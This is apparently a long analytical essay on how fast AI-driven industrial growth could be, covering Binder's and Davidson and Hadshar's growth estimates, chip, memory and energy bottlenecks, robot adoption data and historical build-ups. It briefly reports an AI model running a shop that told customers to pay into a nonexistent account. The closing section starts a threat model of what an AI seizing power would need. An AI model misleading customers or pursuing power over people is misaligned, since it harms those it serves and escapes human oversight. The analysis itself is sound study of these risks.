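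The calculation with digital workers also assumes that hardware prices stay constant. Erdil and Besiroglu call this assumption conservative because computing has been getting cheaper for decades. But Davidson's caution about heavy demand also applies, since hundreds of millions of digital workers would need far more chips than anyone has ever made.

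## Estimates of how fast fully automated industry could grow

The best reply to the argument that supply chains would slow a takeoff is that supply chains can build more of themselves. Steelworks supply machine makers, and machine makers equip mines, power stations and more steelworks. Today nobody can manufacture workers, so there is little point in building factories much faster than the workforce grows. If robots and AI could do all the work, an economy could put most of its output into more factories and robots, which would build still more. Chips, energy and machines would have to grow together, as the critics say, but they might all double every year or two.

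### From directed workers to robot factories

In a 2025 research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated the speed of each stage of this "industrial explosion", first with AI-directed workers, then with robots, and then with nanotechnology.

While people still do the physical work, AI could watch each worker through a phone's camera, give live advice and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. They also expect the number of manual workers to double as office workers who lose their jobs to AI move into manual work. Multiplying these gains and rounding down gives about ten times today's physical output, which Forethought suggests AI could achieve within a few years.

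The tenfold estimate is probably too high. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaking organisation Coefficient Giving, cites official American statistics in which a very good plant produces only about 50% more than an average one from the same inputs. He thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap, because the rest reflects factors such as location and pricing. Twice as many workers would also need more machines. In Davidson's own growth model, unlimited thinking raises output only about fourfold if machines and technology stay the same.

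Once robots replace the workers, growth depends on how quickly factories can produce their own value in new equipment. Davidson and Hadshar write that American manufacturing produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 with $5.4 billion of physical capital. They must mean trillions, since American manufacturers add well over $2 trillion of value a year. The mistake doesn't affect the ratio, which implies that the capital could reproduce itself in about two years. If every new machine started work immediately, growth would compound and the capital would double in about 17 months.

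They expect better management by AI to shorten this by a factor of two to four, and conclude that the number of robots might at first double in about a year. This is a rough estimate, and elsewhere in the note they write "a few years".

Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to be faster, because costs tend to fall as an industry gains experience. For the economy as a whole, costs have halved about once for every three doublings of production. If halving the cost of a robot lets robots multiply twice as fast, the first three doublings might take a year each, the next three might take six months each, and another three might take three months each. After these nine doublings, which would take just over five years, there would be about 500 times as many robots.

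They extrapolate much further, calculating that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10^14 robots that each use as much energy as a human body. That is a billion times the number of humanoids companies had built by 2025. By the time that many robots existed, experience would have cut the doubling time to days or hours.

But robots also need power stations, and people have already built many of those. The world uses about 20 terawatts of energy, and 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth is about 10,000 terawatts, so the energy supply could double only about nine more times. At the same rate of learning, the energy supply's doubling time would fall from a year to six or seven weeks. Davidson and Hadshar warn that one kind of equipment with a slow learning curve could hold back everything else.

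For nanotechnology, which may not be feasible, Davidson and Hadshar rely on comparisons with living things. Some bacteria can double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Because flies and rats have brains and respond to their surroundings, Davidson and Hadshar think small machines might also double in days or weeks. Epoch AI, in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), accepts that fruit flies prove physical things can multiply this fast, but considers them weak evidence about AI. A fruit fly lives on sugar that plants have already made, while an automated economy would also have to do the plants' work.

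### Why industry would lag behind software

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start later than the software explosion because they think physical work is harder to automate. AI companies can train their systems on huge amounts of documents and computer code, but recordings of physical work are expensive to collect. AI research also involves a narrower range of tasks than physical labour, and much of it happens entirely on computers.

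They expect it to run more slowly as well. They estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less and the computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years, while robot technology might take one to four years to double. Copying is an even bigger difference. A company can run millions of copies of a better AI almost as soon as it is trained, but would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design. A complex factory also takes longer to build than an AI takes to train.

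### The von Neumann growth rate

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts, Binder estimates in much more detail how fast an economy could grow if it used machines for all work and reinvested everything it made. John von Neumann showed how to calculate this maximum growth rate.

An invented economy with a single product shows the idea. For every dollar of output, it uses up 50 cents' worth of its own product as materials and energy, and it needs a stock of equipment worth 60 cents. The equipment loses 7% of its value each year. The growth rate is

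0.5 / 0.6 − 0.07 = 0.76 a year.

This rate compounds continuously, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate, or about 11 months.

Real industries differ greatly in how much equipment they need. Suppose that making $100 of machines a year takes $50 of equipment in machine factories and $20 of electricity a year, and that supplying each dollar of electricity a year takes $4 of equipment. The power stations then need $80 of equipment, which brings the total to $130. If nothing wears out and all the new machines go into production, the stock of equipment grows at a rate of 100/130, or 77% a year. If power stations needed twice as much equipment, the rate would fall to 100/210, or 48% a year.

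In Binder's calculation, power stations are far harder to reproduce than machine factories, but the economy still grows quickly because it puts most of its equipment into power stations. This partly answers the objection that every component has to grow together, because the calculation includes that requirement and the components that need the most equipment slow growth without stopping it.

Binder does the same for 398 American industries. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and the latest detailed set covers 2017. He combines them with official figures for the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly these lose value. He then looks for the largest growth rate g that satisfies

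x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

Here x lists the output of every industry, A gives the inputs that each dollar of output uses up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment and K the stock of equipment. Every industry's output must cover what the others use up, what wears out and what growth requires. Only one mix of industries can sustain the fastest rate. In Binder's result, machinery rises from about 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to nearly 20%.

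With free labour and factories running as they do now, the growth rate is 0.61 a year. If every plant ran around the clock except for maintenance, it would be 0.85. Binder calls this emergency utilisation, because the government asks plant managers how much they could produce in a national emergency. After he adds the cost of robots and computing, the rate is 0.788, a doubling time of just under 11 months.

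Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for other rich countries using coarser data. Leaving out two countries with unreliable figures, he found rates from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France, so America is not a special case. But his agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they credit him and a colleague with suggesting their method of comparing factories' output with their capital.

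### What a robot worker costs

Binder also calculates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. If the robot works all 8,760 hours of the year and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year. A robot that costs $30,000 to make would then pay for itself in about six weeks.

The $30,000 figure is a guess at the cost of a mass-produced humanoid. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that a humanoid needs much the same kinds of parts as a car. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized model for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. But elsewhere in the series, Binder puts the current cost of humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $300,000, the payback time would be more than a year. The payback time would also triple if the robot worked at half a person's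 speed and spent a third of its time charging or under repair.

Davidson and Hadshar assume a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year, which would pay for itself in five months. They explain that the number of robots couldn't double that fast, because the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of its factory, which the owner spreads over perhaps ten years. If robots doubled every year, each factory would have to pay for itself in about one year, and that part of the price would rise tenfold. Building factories quickly also costs more. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen their estimate of the doubling time to one or two years, then shorten it again because AI would save the cost of human engineers and managers.

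Robot prices have little effect on Binder's growth rate, since robots make up only 1.4% of output in his fastest-growing economy. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as he expects, the rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and output still doubles in 18 months.

The cost of computing is more uncertain. Binder assumes that a server with eight AI chips can replace about 130 workers. The server and its share of the data centre cost $425,000, or about $3,300 per worker. This relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. If replacing a worker took a hundred times as much computing, it would cost about $330,000, and people would be cheaper for many jobs. Binder acknowledges that a thousandfold error could slow growth a lot, but he doesn't expect such high costs to last, because running AI of a given ability keeps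 getting cheaper.

### Ore, oil, building time and consumption

Binder then adds obstacles that supply-chain critics often mention. Each row of the following table includes everything in the rows above it, and every plant runs at emergency utilisation.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
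| Twice as much equipment for mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays of 1 month for equipment and 6 months for buildings | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption of part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Binder finds that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Miners take the richest ore first, so copper ore now contains about 0.5% copper, compared with 2% in 1900. He estimates that supplying copper for an economy five times as large would take about twice as much mining equipment per tonne. But metal mining is a small part of the economy, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

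Oil is a more serious constraint. People have already used about half of the recoverable oil, and building four times today's stock of capital would use up most of the rest. There is far more coal, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy that ran entirely on electricity from solar panels with four hours of battery storage would grow at 0.45 a year at the costs expected for 2030, and one that ran on nuclear power would grow at 0.50. A reader objected that four hours of storage would not make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed.

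The table accounts for scarce fuel only by doubling the equipment needed for mining and fuel production, a much milder penalty than Binder's own result for solar power. At 0.45 a year, an economy that reinvested half of its net output would take just over three years to double, even with no construction delays.

A construction delay sacrifices more output when growth is fast, because the materials could have been making more machines. In the hypothetical one-product economy, a six-month delay between making equipment and using it cuts growth from 0.76 to 0.56 a year. A two-year delay cuts it to 0.35, and output then takes two years to double. Binder thinks robots working around the clock could build factories in three to six months. Builders would install the materials gradually, so the average delay before materials are used would be about half the construction time. The table's six-month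 delay is therefore cautious by his estimate, though it would be optimistic if factories still took two years to build.

Growth would depend partly on how much people chose to consume rather than reinvest. Binder uses a standard economic model in which they consume nearly half of what would otherwise go into growth, but he thinks competition between companies and countries would lead to more reinvestment than in the model.

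Binder concludes that no combination of scarce resources and building delays could bring growth down to the few percentage points that most economists expect from AI. His figures support this, since even an economy that took three years to double would grow by about 26% a year. To dispute this conclusion, a critic who accepts full automation would have to find a bottleneck that isn't in his tables.

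### Converting today's economy

An economy could grow this fast only once it had the right mix of industries, and today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. In the second part of his series, Binder uses a model with 71 industries to calculate how quickly a planner could change the mix while people kept consuming at least as much as they do now. He mainly follows the supply of energy, because everything needs it and it is the slowest of the important industries to expand.

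Machinery and metal production double within months. Energy production takes about two and a half years to double if plants run around the clock and new ones start work at once. With realistic construction delays and saving rates, it takes four or five years. At a saving rate of 50% and an average delay of six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Taking apart houses and shops for materials would save a few months at most, because people still use most of them and little of what they contain is useful in a factory.

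Binder measures time from the point when AI and robots can already do all the work, which may be years after the first AGI. He also assumes that investors immediately fund rapid growth. But companies might have built many automated factories by then, which would shorten the conversion.

If world output followed the same path as energy production, it would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within one year, which is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. One-year doublings might come later. If every plant ran every hour of the week, with the delays in the table unchanged, Binder's growth rate would rise from 0.59 to 0.95, a doubling time of about nine months. He expects a robot economy to fall between the two rates. The calculation supports a world transformed within about a decade of full automation, much faster than most supply-chain critics expect, but it doesn't support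 a hard takeoff in the physical economy, because the years of conversion come first.

### Better methods and the energy limit

In 2017, American factories used methods suited to expensive labour and to having people present. In the third part of the series, Binder looks for methods that would suit a robot economy, without assuming new inventions. He estimates that such an economy could grow at a rate of 1 to 2 per year, doubling every four to eight months.

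He is most confident about removing things that only human workers need, such as offices, vehicle cabs and payroll departments. This alone raises the rate to 0.88, assuming building times as short as the best companies have achieved and no permit delays. He also expects AI to bring average plants closer to the best ones, to build cheap machines that wear out quickly, and to use more labour where that saves equipment. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment if output doubles every year, since for nearly all of its working life the economy would be far larger than when the machine was built.

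Old production methods could also speed up growth. Binder calculates that if labour had been free, the American economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as that of 2017, because it used more workers and less equipment. A 1947 steel mill that needed fifty workers might therefore suit a robot economy better than a modern mill that needs five. For each of 97 products, Binder's model uses the cheapest of the methods from five different years. With this and his other improvements, the rate reaches about 1.7 or 1.8, depending on how cheaply the machines can be built.

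The fastest figures depend on uncertain comparisons between products that have changed greatly since 1947. Binder also hasn't recalculated how ore depletion would affect the new mix of methods. His estimate of four to eight months is therefore much less secure than his original estimate of about a year.

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, on new technology, begins with energy because it is the tightest limit in Binder's tables. If a solar panel takes 100 units of energy to make and produces 10 units a day, it needs ten days to produce the energy used to make it. Solar power can't multiply faster than that, even if nothing else limits it. Counting everything that goes into supplying solar electricity with current technology, Binder puts this time at about 1.6 years.

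He then designs a system that uses as little material as possible. Its panels are thin plastic films that robots roll out on the ground and replace after a year. With storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Including the factories that make it and supply-chain delays, it could double in 16 days. His other versions take between about ten days and a month to double.

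This is a limit on one part of the economy, not a forecast for the whole economy. The design needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and a battery catalyst that would have to last a year but has been tested for only hundreds of hours. Binder also says that robots and chips might grow more slowly than energy because their supply chains are long. In his tables, free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because steel and machine tool production would then limit growth.

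### Chips, gold and customers

One reader of the first part of the series expected the most advanced chips to be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chip production needs only a small share of the economy's capital, even if computing costs much more than he expects, and that building more plants at once can offset the long wait for new ones. The reader answered that this depends on whether heavy spending can make up for long delays in such a complex industry, and suggested that the shortage might not appear until the fourth doubling. Binder acknowledged that he hadn't investigated chips in detail and that his tables might hide a bottleneck inside a broader industry.

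The reader has the stronger argument. Chips could be a tiny share of all spending and still slow all production if nothing could replace them, just as one slow component can delay a robot with a thousand parts. An average over a whole industry would not show its dependence on ASML's lithography machines.

But a chip shortage might come late. American manufacturing and construction employ about 21 million people. If a server with eight chips can replace 130 workers, automating both industries would take 1.3 million chips, and AI companies already own more than that. If replacing each worker took a hundred times as much computing, it would take 130 million chips. Better software could also let each chip direct more robots, so a software explosion might postpone the shortage by several doublings. Another reader suggested using older kinds of chips, which are easier to make in large numbers.

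Gold and silver are a less worrying problem for Binder. A reader calculated that producing today's supply of both from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy, but nobody would have to do this until the ores ran out. Electronics also uses only a few hundred tonnes of gold a year, and people have already mined more than 200,000 tonnes, most of which they keep as jewellery or bars. Silver may be a harder problem, because industry uses much more of it.

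Another reader asked who would buy all the output, since no one needs a new car every other day. A third compared the situation to building automated factories on an alien planet, where growth wouldn't depend on whether the local animals wanted the products. That comparison answers the question only if whoever controls the factories wants growth for its own sake. If people stay in control, they need a reason to keep building.

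Binder points out that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so consumer demand could drive at least three or four doublings. He calculates that if the economy reinvested half of its output, both the economy and the supply of consumer goods would double every 20 months. Growth beyond what consumers want would need other motives, such as an arms race or projects far larger than anything people build today.

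### What the estimates take for granted

Binder's calculation assumes AGI that works and costs no more than human labour. He says that current systems are not close to this and that his attempts to automate his job have failed. Some tasks might still need people, as in the weak-link models, but he argues that if only one task in twenty did, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

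The calculation also requires robots that can do every kind of industrial work. Binder argues that intelligence is the missing part. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for decades, and people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material and perform surgery. An AI that could do every remote job could presumably operate such machines too.

This is a good argument that capable robots are possible, but it doesn't show that they would be reliable and cheap enough to replace people throughout industry. AI systems can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but maintaining a steelworks is much harder. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical tasks to take longer to automate than cognitive ones, and a takeoff measured from the first AGI would include that extra time.

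Binder expects regulation to slow the growth of automated industry but doubts that it could stop that growth, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. This assumes that other governments would let the country buy the chips and machines it needed.

A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. The comment is fair, because the input-output tables are good evidence of how much equipment factories need but contain no information about when AI will be able to run them.

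New technology could make growth much faster than the tables suggest, but Epoch AI says almost nobody has estimated how hard specific technologies would be to develop. People have thought carefully about how capable AI might become, then assumed that enough of it could build nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch suggests choosing one technology, specifying how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what equipment they can use, and estimating how long they would need to develop it. Its staff could think of only one public example, Binder's work on solar power.

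Epoch's best evidence that such estimates can work comes from space travel. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for spaceflight, about four decades before one reached space. Epoch admits that it chose successful examples and that the failures might make the method look worse. Tsiolkovsky also showed only that such a rocket was possible, not how long it would take to build. The most useful estimate for the dispute over chips would be how long a million expert AIs would need to design a lithography machine that ordinary factories could make.

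## What today's supply chains and past industrial build-ups show

Nobody has run a fully automated economy, so the direct evidence on how fast industry can grow comes from industries that people run. An automated economy would also face the delays that come from equipment and materials, but it might avoid those that come from permits, hiring or the fear of losing money.

### From chip design to the power grid

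AI's supply chain is well funded. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expected to make about $760 billion in capital investments in 2026, according to *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, an opinion column by the management writer Gautam Mukunda in The Korea Times. But several steps in the chain depend on very few firms, which need time to expand. The table gives approximate timelines from recent projects.

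| Step | Main firms | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Broadcom | 2 years or more for a new design |
| Lithography machines | ASML, with mirrors from Zeiss | A year or more from order to delivery |
| Fabrication | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | 2 to 4 years for a new fab |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 2 years or more for a new fab |
| Packaging | Mostly TSMC | About a year |
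| Data centre | Many | 1 to 2 years, or months at the fastest |
| Electricity | Many | Up to 5 years or more for a grid connection |

ASML sells about fifty of its most advanced type of lithography machine a year. Each has more than 100,000 parts, and only the German company Zeiss can make the mirrors. Researchers first printed patterns with the kind of light these machines use in the 1980s, but chipmakers didn't use it in mass production until about 2019.

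Lithography alone would probably not prevent the first few doublings of an industrial explosion, even with only fifty new machines a year. A machine that exposes 150 wafers an hour, runs 80% of the time and has to expose each wafer twenty times can handle about 50,000 wafers a year. A wafer has room for about 60 of the largest chips, so one machine can process up to three million chips a year, before rejects. On the pessimistic estimate, automating American manufacturing and construction would take 130 million chips. A single year's new machines could process that many in about a year if they were used for nothing else. Phone and memory makers also want the machines, so fewer chips would be available for automation.

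The machines also need a fab to house them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and started mass production there at the end of 2024. Its fab in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes less advanced chips, took about a year less. TSMC blamed part of the Arizona delay on a shortage of skilled workers, a shortage that robots might one day solve.

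AI companies have avoided some of the wait by outbidding other customers for existing capacity, but they can't do this for long. If AI chips made up a fifth of a chipmaker's output and demand for them tripled every year, meeting that demand would take three fifths of the output after one year and nearly twice the total after two. Once AI chips took up all the output, their supply could grow only as fast as the chipmaker built fabs or improved its chips.

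Memory makers have already had this problem. AI chips need stacks of fast memory that take about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. As the three main producers shifted capacity to AI, ordinary memory ran short in late 2025 and prices rose steeply. Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its own brand. A memory fab takes two years or more to build, so fabs started in response could bring little relief before late 2027. This supports the speed version of the supply-chain critique, but AI companies could still get memory by paying more, so much of the shortage fell on makers of phones and personal computers.

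The capacity for packaging, the step in which TSMC joins chips to memory, grew much faster. A shortage of packaging limited the supply of AI chips in 2023, so TSMC set out to double its capacity in 2024 and again in 2025. Packaging needs less specialised equipment than fabrication, so it is easier to expand.

Data centres can go up quickly if they have power. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI installed 100,000 GPUs in a former appliance factory in Memphis in 122 days. The local grid couldn't supply enough electricity at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines. Most projects have to wait for the grid. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power plants completed in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, up from less than two years in 2008. Buying turbines is also slow, because the few companies that make large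 ones have sold much of their output years ahead.

Much of the wait for electricity in the United States seems to come from permits and connection queues rather than physical limits. China added about 277 gigawatts of solar power in 2024, more than the United States had installed in its entire history. Solar panels produce their full power for only part of the day, so this was equivalent to perhaps 40 gigawatts of constant supply.

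Chip companies also build cautiously because they have lost billions of dollars in past gluts. A customer that guaranteed to pay for new fabs regardless of demand would probably get them sooner. Current lead times therefore show how fast companies expand when they have to worry about profits, and they might expand faster if they didn't.

### How many robots there are

The International Federation of Robotics, which publishes the standard count of industrial robots, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that the number in use rose by 9% in 2025 and had more than doubled in seven years. Binder calculated that an automated economy could double its output in about a year, roughly seven times as fast as the stock of robots is growing now.

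Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, but the number in use rose by about 400,000, which implies that about a third of the new robots replaced old ones. China installed 59% of the new robots. The federation expects installations to grow from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year. These numbers reflect how many robots factories want to buy while people still do most of the work. Robot makers might expand much faster if their robots could do more jobs.

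Sales of professional service robots, which mostly work outside factories, are growing faster. According to IFR (2026), companies bought almost 250,000 in 2025, an increase of 24%, 117,000 of them for transport and logistics.

Sales of humanoid robots are growing fastest of all, from a tiny base. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports the federation's first count, 7,000 sales for industrial and professional use in 2025. TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) gives a broader estimate of about 13,000 shipments. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three conflicting counts: 19,100, more than 22,000, and an industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000.

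The lowest of these counts comes from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, which had counted only 5,100 shipments in the first half of 2025, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The firm's counts imply that shipments double about every six months. It expects growth to slow later, with shipments reaching half a million a year by 2030.

Few of these robots do factory work. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) estimates that more than 60% went to entertainment, research or the collection of training data. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%. The two firms may classify uses differently, since a company that rents out dancing robots could count as either commercial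 or entertainment. Susanne Bieller, the robotics federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work, and that carmakers were testing fewer than 100 per plant.

### How well the robots work

Tests from 2026 help explain why factories have bought so few of these robots. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested general-purpose robot-control models on tasks they hadn't been specifically trained for, and none succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. When the object was hidden, they succeeded less than 20% of the time. In the simulated tests of *X2Real* (2026), the developers' own model succeeded 53.9% of the time under familiar conditions and 34.3% when conditions changed.

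Some robots fail because they can't work out what to do. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) tested a leading model, π0.5, on a real robot. The model moved a named object to the right place in 19 of 20 trials, but failed all 20 when it had to work out which object to move, such as the one that controls a computer's cursor. It also failed all 20 trials of tasks such as picking out the smallest object. The paper's own system succeeded every time on the same tasks, so better reasoning can fix this kind of failure without better hardware.

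Reasoning doesn't solve every problem in robot control. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tested leading general AI models as robot controllers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 76 of 182 attempts to handle objects, and Anthropic's Fable succeeded in 45, with nine missing results counted as failures. In a separate test of sitting down, Astra found the right place in six attempts. It got within 20 centimetres and tried to sit in five of those, but never succeeded.

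A high success rate can be misleading. According to *Habilis-β* (2026), some models that do well on a single attempt get much worse when they have to repeat the task. The paper proposes measuring tasks per hour and the average time between human interventions. A robot that does one task a minute and succeeds 95% of the time needs help about three times an hour. If a job has twenty steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds only 36% of the time.

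Setting up a robot also takes skilled people. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a robot that puts a bag of accessories into the space left in a package. For this one task, the team had to refine the hardware, the software, how the robot carried out its movements, and how they collected training data.

Robot software can improve quickly. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) tested robot-control programs in simulation before and after self-improvement. Success at fastening screws rose from 9% to 82%, and at stacking bowls from 0% to 86%. But success at inserting a key reached only 18%, and success at making toast stayed at 29%. These gains make it plausible that robots could become useful soon after AI gets good at improving their software. A factory would still need a success rate far above 82%, and the last few percentage points may be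 the hardest to gain.

### AI-run shops and laboratories

Managing a supply chain also involves buying, pricing and scheduling, which an AI can do without a body. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, while people restocked the shelves. The shop's assets fell from $1,000 to less than $800. The model sold metal cubes below cost, let customers talk it into discounts and told some of them to pay into an account that didn't exist.

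Later that year, newer models with better tools for tracking costs and customers mostly stopped losing money, though people could still talk them into foolish deals. This is quick progress, but running a snack shop for AI researchers is only weak evidence about whether an AI could run a chip factory.

Automated laboratories have had some success with narrower tasks. In 2023, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory spent 17 days trying to make 58 materials that computers had predicted. Its developers reported 41 successes, but outside chemists argued that the measurements had been misinterpreted and that the lab had made nothing new. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5 had designed experiments for an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures for making proteins without living cells, and OpenAI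 said the cost of making a protein fell by 40%.

The protein trial supports the reply to Kelly that AI could speed up research by running many experiments at once. But people still prepared and loaded the chemicals, and both laboratories relied on equipment and materials from ordinary suppliers.

### Factories built in a hurry

The United States made about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, so production doubled every year on average, with human workers and 1940s technology. Shipyards took about 230 days to build each of the first Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, but later cut the average to about 42 days.

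The economy as a whole grew much more slowly, by about 75% in the same four years, or 15% a year. At that rate, output would have taken almost five years to double. Aircraft production could grow faster because the government moved workers, metal and factories from other uses. Carmakers stopped making cars for civilians in early 1942, and millions of unemployed people found jobs. By 1944, unemployment was just over 1%, so there were few people left to hire.

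People who expect an industrial explosion can reasonably argue that robots would remove this limit on labour. But war production also depended on existing factories, and new ones took time to become productive even when they had the highest priority. Ford began building a huge bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, in 1941 and reached its target of one bomber an hour only in 1944. Other factories needed machine tools before they could start, and machine-tool production rose roughly sixfold between 1939 and 1942. The war record therefore fits Binder's view that an economy would first spend several years converting to the right mix of industries. It can't show how fast robots could keep expanding production after that.

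Tesla's factory in Shanghai is a more recent example. Tesla says it took 168 working days, or about eight months, to go from permits to a finished plant. Construction began in January 2019, and the first cars reached buyers at the end of December. This supports Binder's assumption that a large factory can take months rather than years to build. But Tesla already made the same car in California, the early cars used many imported parts, and the local government helped with permits. The project shows how fast a company can build a factory when the design, the equipment and most suppliers already exist, but not how long it takes to create those suppliers.

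The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, also needed new industries. In a column in The Korea Times, Mukunda uses the project to argue that brilliant people are not enough. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for only 4% of the cost, while about 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Mukunda credits this calculation to the historian Alex Wellerstein, who made the comparison in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) using figures from an existing table. The same figures appear in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

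The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion up to the end of 1945, including $74 million for Los Alamos and $70 million for other research and development. Nearly three quarters of the money went on plant, which Wellerstein takes to mean construction and other one-off costs rather than daily operations. He quotes Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, who told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein thinks Germany was nowhere near a bomb mainly because it never started industrial production, though its scientists were not too far behind.

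This is good evidence that knowing how to make something is not enough, but the percentages are shares of cost and don't show how much time better thinking could have saved. The project built several kinds of plant at once because nobody knew which would work best. The Y-12 uranium plant cost a quarter of the total, and the government shut most of it down soon after the war because another method was better. The project had also tried centrifuges and given up on them. Modern centrifuges enrich uranium with a small fraction of the electricity that either method used. A more intelligent designer might therefore have needed fewer and smaller plants, but would still have needed some.

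The project also created a new industry in less than three years, including factories for materials that nobody had ever produced in quantity. The National Park Service dates the project's official creation to August 1942, and the first test explosion came in July 1945. The project employed about 130,000 people and used less than 1% of what the United States spent on the war. But the country already had engineers, construction firms and power stations. An AI with access to a similar economy might build something just as new in a similar time or less, whereas an AI that had to replace the economy would have a far larger task.

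### Why daily life has changed so little

By the middle of 2026, AI was solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, but daily life had hardly changed for most people, who still commuted, worked at computers and collected salaries. American productivity was growing at a decent but unremarkable rate, and long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than ten years before.

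One explanation is that the limits are real. Mukunda argues that AI has advanced furthest in fields such as coding and mathematics because it can find out quickly whether an answer is right. Cancer research is slower because, as Kelly said, experiments have to wait for living things. Even in software, where Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of the code its engineers merge, people still have to decide what to build, make sure it works and persuade customers to use it.

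Mukunda's historical example is less helpful to his case. In 1903 the scientist Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aircraft fell into the Potomac River. The Wrights succeeded after testing as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. They needed experiments, as Mukunda says, but their success also shows that clever people with little money can find quick, cheap experiments that a better-funded rival has missed. A superintelligence might be very good at finding such experiments.

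The other explanation is that it is too early to tell. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but by around 1920 electric motors supplied only about half of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners had to redesign whole factories before electricity made them much more productive. ChatGPT came out less than four years ago, and the most capable models are only months old. If AI follows the same pattern, a small effect by 2026 is weak evidence about how large the effect will eventually be.

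But the history of electricity also shows that such a lag can last for decades. Anyone who expects a short one has to believe that AI will speed up its own adoption, for example by redesigning factories and business processes. People who believe in an industrial explosion expect this, but nobody has seen it happen on a large scale so far.

The evidence from 2026 counts strongly against any theory that the world changes within weeks of AI surpassing people at difficult intellectual work. Kelly's prediction of "not much" was right in that respect. The same evidence counts much less against a takeoff that starts when AI can do nearly all jobs, because today's robots still fail at simple household tasks. If robots could reliably do most factory work and their numbers still took seven years to double, that would be much better evidence that the limits are real.

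## Whether an AI must control supply chains to take power

As long as factories and robots multiply slowly, an AI that tried to take power soon would have to rely on other people's equipment and workers. According to the power version of the supply-chain critique, such an AI would fail, or at least couldn't stay in power for long. An AI that dominated the world would need four things: hardware to run on, a way to repair and replace that hardware, energy, and the means to defend itself or coerce others. The critique is right only if the AI must own at least one of these, rather than buying it, borrowing it or getting people to provide it.

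### Four needs

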